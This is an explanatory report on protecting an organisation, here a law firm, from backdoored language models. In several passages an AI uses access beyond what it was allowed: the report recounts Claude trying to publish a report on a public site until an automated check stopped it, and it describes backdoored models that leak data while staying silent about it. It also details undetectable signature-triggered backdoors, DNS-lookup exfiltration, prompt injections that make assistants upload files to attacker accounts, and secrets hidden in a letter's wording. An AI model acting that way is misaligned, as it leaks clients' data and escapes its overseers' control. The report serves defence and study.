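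Microsoft's scanner has the practical advantage of returning the suspected trigger with each flag. A person can then try the phrase and see what the model does, which might take minutes. However, a phrase that changes a model's behaviour is not proof of an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data.

The law firm is in an easier position than the hub because it needs only one model and can choose another if a scanner flags its first choice, even if the flag is probably false. A negative result gives only limited reassurance. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, but only for the kinds of backdoor that the scanner detects 88% of the time. For a length trigger or a carefully concealed leak, the probability might hardly change.

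### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The tests described so far could in principle be improved, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no improvement would help against some backdoors. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

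Their first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Let $h$ be the honest classifier. The backdoored one is, in outline,

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the attacker has the private key, so only the attacker can produce an input that passes the check. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find a difference between $\tilde h$ and $h$. If the signature scheme is secure, benchmarks and query-based searches for triggers would therefore miss the backdoor. Even someone who obtained several working triggers could not make a new one.

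This result assumes that the tester sees only the model's answers. The law firm also has the weights, and a signature check built into a network might be visible there. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable to testers with full access for only two simple kinds of model, those built with a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start it. Distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

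The second proof doesn't cover modern language models, because they have dozens of layers and developers train them very differently. Whether someone could plant a backdoor in a language model that is undetectable even with all the weights is therefore an open question. The first result probably does carry over, since choosing the next token is a kind of classification. If so, a customer who can only query a hosted model can never rule out a backdoor by testing, and a firm with a local model is better placed because it has the weights.

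*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging about attackers who can only poison training data. Such an attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by using the same training process. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor never works.

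Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples increased. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the law firm would have none until after a leak. The result could then help the firm work out the trigger from contracts that had and hadn't caused a leak. But the proof doesn't apply if the attacker wrote the rule directly into the weights, which the stranger who published the firm's model could have done.

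## Restricting what can leave the system

No test can show the law firm that the stranger's model is clean, but the firm can restrict outbound connections (egress) so that a backdoor has nowhere to send data. A firewall blocks a forbidden connection regardless of what triggered the model to attempt it, and it also stops leaks that involve no backdoor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which its model Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but was stopped by an automated check.

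The restrictions have to be in software that the model can't influence. Telling a backdoored model never to email strangers achieves little, because the attacker can train it to ignore the instruction when the trigger appears. Even a model without a backdoor enforces such rules unreliably. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), attackers extracted private data from agents through ordinary conversation. They kept the model from recognising that privacy was at stake, so it never started the checks it was supposed to run.

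*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies from five countries, covers AI systems that one organisation develops and another runs on its own premises. It recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, placing them behind firewalls that allow only listed destinations, and monitoring the network. The law firm can add these protections in layers, starting with the machine that holds the weights.

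### From the model server to the lawyer's screen

The inference server, which runs the model, must receive prompts from the firm's other software and return answers, but it doesn't need to start connections to anything else. The firm can therefore remove the server's route to the internet and copy new model files onto it from another machine. Malicious code in the model package, such as a trojan or a data-stealing loader script, then can't send contracts out directly. This doesn't block a planted tool call, because the call leaves the server as ordinary text.

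The tools should run in a separate process with its own account, preferably on another machine. That process holds the email password, so code on the inference server has no access to it. Commands and scripts that the model writes should run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment containing only the files for the current task. The *Sleeper Cell* backdoor copies environment variables, but in a clean sandbox these contain no passwords or keys. The sandbox may still contain sensitive files, such as a contract, so its connections should be limited too.

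A default-deny firewall refuses every outgoing connection except those to destinations on a list. The law firm might list its mail server, its document store and one legal research service. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, since an attacker can register a new address in minutes. A short permitted list blocks both the planted commands that download a script from an attacker's server and Zhang and Pei's web request disguised as a search. The same rule should cover the file server, where the firm may run scripts the model wrote.

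Data can also escape through the name lookup that comes before a connection. To reach a website, software first asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numerical address, and DNS servers may forward the request to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain can then read any stolen data included in the requested name, even if the firewall blocks the connection.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw of this kind in Anthropic's coding agent. Malicious text in a project could make the agent send access keys from a developer's machine inside DNS requests. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025. The public record, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of commands that the agent could run without asking for permission.

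A DNS name can hold about 250 characters, which is enough for a password. A contract of 30,000 characters would take about 200 lookups, which a computer can make in seconds. The firm can close this route by letting its servers query only an internal name server that answers for permitted destinations and forwards no other queries.

These restrictions don't cover the lawyer's own computer, which can normally open any website. Remote images in the chat window load from that computer without passing through the server's firewall, so the firm must also block outside content in the chat window.

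### Narrow tools and human approval

The firm can't block its mail server without giving up email, so the email tool needs its own rules. The program behind the tool could accept only recipients whom a lawyer has linked to the current matter, and attach only files that a lawyer has chosen. The tool for reading documents could open one client's folder at a time. The recipient check would block MetaBackdoor's email to a fixed address, but it would not help if the attacker were the opposing party, who is a legitimate recipient.

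The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks (reproduced by the Privacy Guides Community, 2026). Taken literally, this rules out an agent that reads confidential contracts and sends email. According to TechInformed, the guidance also calls for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as network egress.

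At the law firm, a lawyer would approve each message to an outsider. The approval screen should show the recipients, the attachments and the full text exactly as the tool will send them, because a backdoored model could leave the leak out of its summary. The lawyer would then have a fair chance of catching an unfamiliar recipient or a paragraph from another client's contract.

That chance depends on how carefully people read the requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. To measure this better, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They stopped 143 of the commands,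 or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Lawyers would probably do better than 13.6%, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a letter to opposing counsel is more like a plan than a routine command.

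If they didn't, and each leaking email were caught or missed independently of the others, the firm would have only about a 52% chance of catching at least one of the first five. Frequent approval requests also tempt people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that skips approval. The firm would do better to require approval only for messages to outsiders and let internal ones be sent without it.

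A classifier could back up the lawyer, but it makes mistakes too. Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks designed to get past it, even after the company had strengthened it. The firm would also have to run a trusted classifier on its own machines to avoid sending the contracts to a provider.

### When a permitted service carries the data

Even a short list of permitted destinations can still let data out. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* documents a case from October 2025 in which a hosted Claude assistant could run code. By default, that code could reach only a few approved sites, mostly sources of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own service, where any customer can store files. A document with malicious instructions made the assistant upload the user's data to the attacker's account there. One upload could hold 30 MB, roughly a thousand contracts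 of 30,000 characters.

Anthropic received the report on 25 October and rejected it within an hour as out of scope, but confirmed five days later that such flaws were in scope. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same gap in Claude Cowork, a new assistant for office work. The virtual machine that ran its code blocked almost every other site, but the assistant uploaded a loan document with financial figures and partial social security numbers to the researchers' account without needing anyone's approval. Both demonstrations used malicious documents, but Embrace The Red points out that a backdoor in the model could exploit the same gap.

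Permitting a domain means permitting every account on it. Strangers also have accounts on the law firm's file-sharing service, its email provider and any electronic signature service it uses. Embrace The Red suggests that the assistant's provider allow connections only to the logged-in user's own account. The firm could do something similar by sending all requests through a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the firm's credentials and refuses requests containing any others. The firm would also have to disable sharing with outsiders, because an attacker could still get a file from the firm's own account through a sharing link.

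Limiting where the system can send data also does not prevent leaks in material the firm sends out deliberately, such as an approved letter with a message hidden in its wording or a published fine-tuned model that has memorised private training data.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control adds a record of what the model had read before it wrote something. Each document carries a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. If $R(x)$ and $R(y)$ are the permitted readers of two documents, anything the model writes after reading both gets the label

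$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

so only people who may read both documents may read the result. Software outside the model then allows a message $z$ to go to a set of recipients $S$ only if $S \subseteq R(z)$.

Suppose the firm's lawyers, the client and opposing counsel may all read a draft contract, but only the lawyers and the client may read a memo that gives the client's highest settlement offer. If the model reads both documents and writes a letter, the letter may go to the client but not to opposing counsel, even if it never mentions the offer. The letter's label depends on what the model read, so the rule blocks an offer hidden in the wording even if the software can't detect it.

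In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft that tracks such labels. They tested it on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, in which attackers use malicious text to try to take control of the agent. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. But Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trustworthy, and the law firm doesn't know whether its model is.

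That assumption matters in a later system built on FIDES, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The system lets a tool send data out if all the recipients are allowed to read it, or if the model decided to send it without having seen any untrusted text. A backdoor triggered by a date needs no untrusted text, so the model could leak a memo under the second condition. To prevent this, the firm would have to apply the recipient rule in every case.

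### A system that doesn't trust the model

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system designed on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. The paper explicitly includes poisoned models in this assumption. The model can't call tools directly. It writes a plan in a small language of tool calls and "if" statements, and a separate program carries out the plan.

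Private values such as passport numbers stay in a database, and the model sees only the names of the entries unless the user agrees to share more. When the program looks up a value or opens a file, it labels the data and everything derived from it. Before each outside call, it checks whether the user has allowed the recipient to receive the data being sent. If the user hasn't decided, the program prompts them and saves the answer.

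An attacker might try to learn something from whether a call went through, for example with a plan that makes a harmless-looking call only if an earlier one failed. GAAP therefore continues after a refusal and labels the error message as private, so any later call that depends on it also needs permission.

The researchers tried seven attacks on 20 tasks. They measured cost and time on two larger public sets of tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

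| | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that leaked data in at least one task | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Cost of running both public sets | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

When a second AI model judged each tool call, five of the seven attacks still succeeded on some tasks. GAAP modestly reduced task completion. It finished two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent, performed about the same on AgentDojo and did 10% worse on AgentDyn, where tasks take more unexpected turns. Some failures happened because GAAP writes instructions before the results they apply to are available. In one, the plan allowed only one purchase attempt, but the shop then required the buyer to enter a one-time code and try again.

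All seven attacks used malicious text, so the experiment didn't test backdoored weights. GAAP's design still gives good reason to expect it to work against a backdoor, because its checks don't depend on why the model wrote a bad plan. However, the checks require an accurate description of each tool. For example, an email tool's description must state that the recipient will see the text.

GAAP also doesn't protect anything that the user types into the prompt, so a lawyer at the firm who pasted in a contract would bypass the labels. Stanley and colleagues ran GAAP with GPT-5.6-Sol. The firm's 8-billion-parameter model is much less capable, so it would probably write worse plans and complete fewer tasks.

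### When labels spread too far

If a model remembers its work, everything it writes after reading the settlement memo carries the memo's label, and it can end up barely able to write to anyone. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this problem, known as label creep, in groups of agents that pass work to each other. Most of their experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. They measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a high-sensitivity label.

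With five agents and four sensitive calls, passing all the work through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. Dividing the work among more agents reduced how far the labels spread, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive calls to a few agents also helped, but no arrangement stopped the spread completely.

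The simulation didn't use a language model, and it counted every labelled call as a loss, although a label blocks a call only if the recipient isn't allowed to see the data. In GAAP's 20 tasks, the spread of labels caused no failures. Those tasks mostly involved small items such as a date of birth, whereas a law firm's documents are long and overlap. The firm could limit the problem by starting the model with an empty memory for each matter and giving it only the documents it needs.

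Sometimes a lawyer will still have to remove a label, for example to send opposing counsel a letter that the model wrote after reading an internal memo. The lawyer must then approve the letter, which again risks letting a hidden message out. The lawyer could avoid this risk by having the model rewrite the letter without access to the memo.

Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Their own system finished 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked. If lawyers' attention fades with repetition, as the testers' did, they should catch more of the bad requests when they have fewer to review.

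### What logs can detect

Default-deny rules make logs more useful. The inference server should never start an outside connection, so the firm should investigate even one refused attempt. On an open network, the same attempt could easily go unnoticed among thousands of normal connections. The firm should also record every name lookup and the full contents of every tool call. Warning signs include a recipient with no connection to the matter, an email sent during a task that asked only for a summary, and a burst of lookups for long, meaningless names.

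The NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs and intermediate states, setting up automatic alerts and keeping unalterable backups of the logs. The newer guidance that TechInformed describes goes further by recommending several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can compare an agent's reports with the system's records. This comparison matters for a backdoored model, since the *Sleeper Cell* model almost never mentioned stealing data in its replies. The guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

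Logs usually reveal a leak only after the data has gone. The firm can still use them to work out which contracts leaked and whom to warn, and the inputs logged before the leak may help it identify the trigger. If a message is hidden in a letter's wording, the log shows only a normal letter to a normal recipient. The logs also contain text from the contracts, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the originals.

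### What full isolation costs

The firm could give the model no tools and put it on a server that only a few office computers can reach. These restrictions would barely limit its usefulness for summarising contracts, because all the information for the summary is in the document.

Other work would suffer more, because the model couldn't look up a recent judgment, check a company register or send a reply, and staff would have to copy material back and forth. Partial isolation also takes effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. If the restrictions become too inconvenient, lawyers may start pasting contracts into an outside chatbot, which would defeat the purpose of running a local model.

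Separating private data from outside requests, as Zhang and Pei recommend, would avoid most of these drawbacks. A second model with web access but no client documents could do the legal research. Lawyers would have to write the research questions themselves, because the stranger's model could leak the contract's contents in any question it wrote, and they would have to leave out details that identify the client.

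## Provenance records and rules for admitting models

Limits on outbound traffic reduce the damage a backdoored model can do, but the law firm also wants to avoid running one. To decide which models to admit, it needs to know where each one came from and what went into it. A hash identifies a file but doesn't record that history.

### What a provenance record adds to a hash

A provenance record lists a model's ingredients and the people who handled it. For the stranger's legal model, a complete record would name the base model, the legal documents in the fine-tuning data, the training code and its settings, whoever ran the training, and every later conversion, such as quantisation. It would give a hash for each ingredient where possible, so that "Qwen3-8B" means one exact set of files.

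In 2023 Google proposed that developers treat training like a software build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. Training data then counts as a dependency, like a code library. If someone finds a flaw in a training framework, users with provenance records can quickly identify which models need retraining. The same records would let them find models trained on a poisoned dataset.

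### Signed build records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built. An SLSA record covers the finished file, the system that built it, the build settings and the dependencies, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). The record uses in-toto, a general format for signed statements about steps in a supply chain. The manifest in an OMS model signature is also an in-toto statement. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the manifest can include dataset and hardware details as well as file hashes.

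If $h$ stands for a hash, a training record and a conversion record for the firm's model would make these two claims:

$$(h_{\text{base}},\ h_{\text{data}},\ h_{\text{code}}) \rightarrow h_{\text{model}} \qquad\qquad h_{\text{model}} \rightarrow h_{\text{4-bit}}$$

The output listed in the first record is the input listed in the second, so the firm can trace the 4-bit file on its server back to the base model. If a record is missing, the firm can see where the known history stops.

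Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a fuller training record that also covers how the developer sampled the data, the library versions, the random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The signature ties the record to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can pass off another file as the model the record describes.

An SLSA record is most convincing when the build platform writes and signs it, because the publisher then can't easily leave out a dataset. In 2023 Google considered this simple only for training that doesn't need GPUs. The stranger probably used his own GPUs, in which case trusting a record he signed would still mean trusting him.

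Researchers are working on stronger evidence. *Sentry* (2025) describes Atlas, a system that runs its recording software in protected hardware to guard against tampering. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private data it used. Either approach could support the stranger's claim that he trained on the dataset he declared, but that dataset could still contain 250 poisoned documents he never noticed.

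### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists all the components of a finished product, along with its licences and known limitations, whereas a build record describes one process. Software companies already use bills of materials to find products that contain a vulnerable library. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cyber security agencies, published a list of 50 minimum elements for such a document in May. They include the model's hash, its lineage, its training methods, and the origin and sensitivity of each dataset. An author who doesn't have the model file should mark its hash as unknown instead of leaving it out. A short version for the law firm's model might look like this, with invented details:

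| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author of this document | The law firm's IT department |
| Model and version | Legal assistant 8B, version 1.2 |
| Producer | A Hugging Face username, real identity unknown |
| Lineage | Fine-tune of Qwen3-8B, according to the producer |
| Model hash (SHA-256) | 3f9a…c21e |
| Chat template hash (SHA-256) | 90d4…7be8 |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning, code not published |
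| Dataset provenance | "Public contracts", no list of sources |
| Dataset hash | Unknown |
| Conversion | 4-bit GGUF file c81d…04fa, made by the firm from 3f9a…c21e |

The G7 list doesn't require a separate hash for the chat template, but the firm should include one because an attacker can change the template alone. The firm should also note which entries it has checked. One tool described in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* similarly labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. In this example, the firm could check the lineage by comparing the weights with Qwen's, but it would have to take the dataset description on trust.

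### How much publishers disclose

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69.

That average makes the documentation look better than it is in one respect and worse in another. Every model got 20 points for required fields such as the document's serial number, which say nothing about how anyone trained the model. On the other hand, almost every model lost 12 points for three fields that were nearly always empty, including one for "autonomy type". The individual fields are more informative:

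| Information | Models that had it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73% |
| Any named dataset | 38,542 | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 24,884 | 25% |

A firm that required a named dataset would therefore reject about 61% of these models. Some of their publishers may have described the data in prose that the tool missed. Erfan and colleagues measured only whether a field had an entry, not whether the entry was true, and a malicious publisher can fill in every field.

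Large developers disclose little about their training data too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that major AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the areas where they were most secretive. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. Companies that release open models scored above the average.

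A truthful and complete record can still describe a compromised model, because someone may have deceived or breached an honest publisher. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of joint guidance from agencies in eight countries. The guidance recommends using trusted sources but warns that they don't remove all risk.

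### An admission process

Because no single record or test is enough, the firm needs a fixed procedure that combines them. Tan and colleagues propose a gate with three outcomes: allow, quarantine or block. A model with missing evidence goes into quarantine until someone supplies the evidence or decides to reject it. Theirs is a position paper without experimental results, but the design is sensible, and a small organisation could run a simple version by hand:

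| Step | What the firm does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Request | States the task, the data and the tools the model would need | An approved model can already do the work |
| Source check | Identifies the publisher and reads the provenance records | Nobody can say who made the model |
| Pinned version and hash | Downloads one exact version to an isolated machine and hashes every file | A hash or signature doesn't match |
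| Scan | Checks file formats, custom code, the chat template and the weights | Unsafe files or an unexplained change |
| Trial | Runs the model on invented contracts with fake secrets | A fake secret appears where it shouldn't |
| Approval | Has a named person approve this version for stated data and tools | A question from an earlier step is still open |
| Re-check | Repeats the affected steps after every update | The new version fails a step |
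| Withdrawal | Removes the hash from the approved list and stops every copy | |

The firm would reject the stranger's model at the source check, because it knows only a username and can't identify the dataset. Rejecting the model there would save the work of the later steps and would probably be right, since even a clean scan would leave considerable doubt.

The person who approves a model shouldn't be the one who asked for it. Approval should cover only the stated use. A model approved to summarise contracts without tools needs new approval before anyone connects it to email, because that connection gives it a new way to leak data.

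### Planted fake secrets

For the trial, the firm could reuse the invented contracts from its backdoor tests and put a unique detail in each, such as a made-up client name, an account number or a password for an account that exists only to raise an alarm. The firm would then connect the model's tools to dummy services and search every email, web request, name lookup and generated file for these details. Because each detail appears in only one contract, a leaked detail would show which contract the model was reading, which may help to identify the trigger.

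If a contract contains a password, the password may be harmless in a summary of that contract, but finding it in an email to an unknown address is strong evidence of a problem. The trial misses a backdoor if its trigger never comes up, and searching for exact text would miss a secret hidden in the model's choice of words. There seems to be little published evidence on how often such trials catch backdoored language models.

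The firm can also leave fakes among its real documents after approval, when rarer triggers have more chances to occur. Suppose one document in 50 is a fake and a backdoor leaks 100 documents chosen at random. The chance that at least one fake is among them is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

The firm would still have to notice a leaked fake, either in outgoing traffic or when the attacker tries the password. If a backdoor leaks a single document, there would be only a 2% chance that the document is fake.

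### What an update changes

Repeating every check after every small change would be slow. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) proposes tying each result to the hashes of everything it depended on, the policy in force and the setting where the system runs. A result stays valid only while none of these change. At the law firm, a new chat template would invalidate the result of the fake-secret trial, but a malware scan of the unchanged weight files could remain valid.

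This works only if the list of dependencies is complete. Software teams have had trouble with this for years, and the same paper cites work that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. If the firm forgot to list the template as a dependency of the trial, an attacker could change the template and the old pass would still look valid. A firm with only one or two models can avoid this risk by repeating the whole trial after each update.

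### Finding every copy of a bad model

Suppose a researcher reports that the file with hash 3f9a…c21e has a backdoor. The firm looks it up in its inventory:

| Model | Hash | Made from | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's original | 3f9a…c21e | Qwen3-8B | Archive |
| 4-bit copy | c81d…04fa | 3f9a…c21e | Contract server |
| Fine-tune on the firm's contracts | 5e47…b390 | 3f9a…c21e | Test server |
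| 4-bit copy of that fine-tune | a96b…17dc | 5e47…b390 | Two partners' laptops |
| Research model | 18c3…f562 | A different base model | Research server |

A search for the reported hash finds only the archived file, which nobody is running. The "made from" column leads to three more models, including the one on the laptops. In general, the firm starts with the set $B$ of known bad hashes and keeps adding every model $x$ for which

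$$\text{parents}(x) \cap B \neq \varnothing$$

until it finds no more. For a merged model, the parents include every component, and for a model with an adapter, they include the adapter.

Someone may also have copied a file without recording it. The firm can find exact copies, even renamed ones, by hashing the large files on its computers and backups. A converted file has a different hash, so this won't identify unrecorded conversions, and staff should have to register every new model file before they can load it. If each server checks hashes against the approved list at startup, removing a hash also stops a forgotten copy from starting again, but a model that is already running has to be shut down separately.

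The firm should withdraw its own fine-tune too, because the extra training may not have removed the backdoor.

### Which credentials to replace

The firm should first disconnect the affected machines and keep their logs. Otherwise it might issue new passwords that the attacker can steal as well. What it replaces then depends on what the model or its code could reach:

| What happened | Credentials to replace |
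|---|---|
| The model could use an email or document tool | The tool's password or access token, if the model could read it or make the tool reveal it |
| The model could run commands | Every key and password in the files and environment variables those commands could read |
| Malicious code in the package ran on a machine | Everything stored on or typed into that machine, including administrator passwords, model-hub tokens and signing keys |
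| The model read documents containing passwords | Those passwords, including any that belong to clients |
| The firm fine-tuned the model on such documents | Any passwords in the training data, if outsiders could query the model or get its weights |

The firm should replace every credential that was within reach, even if the logs show no theft, because they may be incomplete. It should also cancel the old credentials, since a stolen access token can keep working after a password change. If the attacker could have taken a signing key, signatures made with it since the model arrived are no longer good evidence.

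The firm can't replace a leaked contract, so it has to work out which clients' documents the model read and decide whom to tell. This is easier if the inventory records when each copy of the model went into service.

### What the law requires

Two cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act bear on backdoors. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the second duty requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to protect the model and its infrastructure adequately.

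A regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 sets the current dates for high-risk systems:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Already applies |

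High-risk systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

These duties would do little for the law firm. Summarising contracts for clients is probably not a high-risk use, and an 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The stranger probably has no duties as a model provider. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which roughly means it used more than a third of the original training compute. A legal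 fine-tune would normally use far less.

Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but must still publish a summary of their training content, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). This summary might help the firm choose a base model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both cybersecurity duties. One practical difficulty is that Article 15 doesn't specify how much testing for poisoned components is enough.

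A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. This duty covers software components in general and doesn't require a history of a model's training data.

### What official bodies advise

The joint guidance that New Zealand republished comes closest to an admission process. It tells organisations to require bills of materials, keep a registry of approved model versions, test each new version before use, and prepare an incident plan for their AI supply chain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised it in March. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the NSA as the US signatory, not CISA, the civilian cyber security agency.

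The guidance also suggests fine-tuning and pruning (removing some weights) to reduce some poisoning attacks. The law firm should rely least on this part of the guidance, because prepared backdoors survived retraining well in experiments.

CISA contributed to the voluntary G7 list, which acknowledges that a bill of materials isn't sufficient by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA also joined the NSA and the FBI in guidance on AI data, which covers poisoning and compromised data suppliers from planning through monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*.

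NIST's most relevant new document was still unfinished in late 2026. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general security framework to AI. It includes supply chain risk (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). Public comments closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the project's status as reviewing comments.

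None of this advice binds the law firm by itself. A client could make it binding by writing it into a contract. After a leak, a firm that had ignored the advice might also find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

### Excluding models by origin

Some organisations refuse all models from certain countries or companies, most often Chinese ones. The main argument is that a government can pressure a developer, and no available test could then show that the model is clean. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The joint guidance tells organisations to consider who controls a supplier and whether that could change, but its advice on ownership names no such country.

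Supporters also point to tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. In September 2025 a NIST centre found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions.

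Both are good reasons to be cautious about those particular models, but neither is evidence of a planted backdoor. CrowdStrike thought the difference was probably an unintended effect of training. Any outsider can exploit a model that obeys malicious instructions, and a firm can test for this weakness directly, whatever the model's origin.

Opponents of exclusion argue that it targets the wrong thing. A ban on Chinese developers would not have stopped the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face, because the model carried an American company's name. Poisoned web pages can reach a developer in any country. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025, but much of the concern was about data sent to servers in China, and a local model doesn't send its prompts to the developer in normal use.

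A ban is also hard to define. Microsoft publishes a converted copy of Qwen3-8B, which would be admitted under a rule based on the uploader but excluded under one based on the base model. The second rule is more consistent, since conversion wouldn't reliably remove a backdoor from the original weights. But that rule depends on truthful lineage records, and it would also exclude the many fine-tunes built on Qwen.

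A law firm with ordinary commercial clients would probably reduce its risk more by refusing models from anonymous publishers than by refusing all models from a particular country. But if the firm acts against a foreign government or a company close to it, that government would have a motive to read the firm's contracts and perhaps the power to make a developer help. Excluding models from that country's developers, and everything built on them, would then be a reasonable precaution even without evidence of a backdoor.
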